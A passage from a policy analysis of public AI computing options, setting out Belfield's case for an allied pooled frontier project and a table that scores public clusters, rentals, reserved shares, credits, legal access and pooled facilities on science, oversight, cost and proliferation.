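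Belfield also ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. This is partly because members would have to tell one another about planned training runs, which would make a secret run harder. He puts the national project first for security and the allied project last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, so a reader who cares most about feasibility could reasonably reverse his conclusion.

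The feasibility objections are strong. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and rising costs. The EU spent about two years preparing its gigafactories, although its members already shared institutions and a budget. The leading cluster might grow more than sixfold while a wider alliance negotiated. Belfield's plan is to begin with a pilot and decide on each larger cluster separately, as CERN did with its accelerators. This would also give every parliament a chance to withdraw every year or two.

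Washington might also refuse to share models it considers a military advantage. Allies might not want to spend billions on a machine that another government controls. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to build their own, since they make most of the equipment that chip factories need. He regards that as a second-best choice, partly because several rely on the United States for defence.

### The options compared

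The table scores each option as good, fair or poor. A good score for cost means taxpayers pay little, and a good score for proliferation means the option adds little danger. The scores assume a public cluster two years behind industry, one rented training run a year the size of Grok 4's, a 1% reserved share, and a pooled facility like the one Belfield proposes. The scores are judgements, and the one for public-private machines could change a great deal with the terms of the contract.

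| Option | Science | Oversight | Public-interest models | Cost | Delivery | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging public cluster | Good: steady time for many groups | Fair: trains inspectors but opens no company records | Good: can train models far larger than Apertus | Fair: $53 billion over four years | Fair: medium-sized machines have arrived in two years | Good: better open-weight models already exist |
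| Short rentals | Fair: answer one large question at a time | Fair: add testing capacity, if companies grant access | Fair: train a model but cannot serve it for long | Good: $1–1.5 billion per run | Fair: quick only when chips are available | Fair: give a newcomer a very large run |
| Reserved share | Good: grows as industry does | Fair: provides chips but no records | Good: 1% of one site could train Apertus in two weeks | Good: companies bear most of it | Poor: needs a new law, and companies can evade it | Good: small blocks, with the owner watching |
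| Company credits | Fair: suit the study of existing models | Poor: the inspected company controls the supply | Poor: expire, and work on one platform | Good: free to taxpayers | Good: available within days | Good: companies can refuse suspicious users |
| Legal access | Fair: reveals unpublished results | Good: reaches the newest models and records | Poor: provides no training compute | Good: mostly staff | Fair: needs scarce experts and willing courts | Good: parameters stay with the company |
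| Public-private machine | Fair: depends on the hours reserved for academics | Poor: opens no records, and partners may resist scrutiny | Fair: large enough, if partners allow long runs | Good: investors supply most of the capital | Fair: Lux is running, but Solstice is only planned | Fair: many kinds of user share one large site |
| Pooled facility | Fair: frontier scale, but few academics could enter | Fair: members see the joint project but not its rivals | Good: frontier models for every member | Poor: hundreds of billions, even if shared | Poor: many governments must agree, repeatedly | Fair: tight security, but one more developer until it absorbs others |
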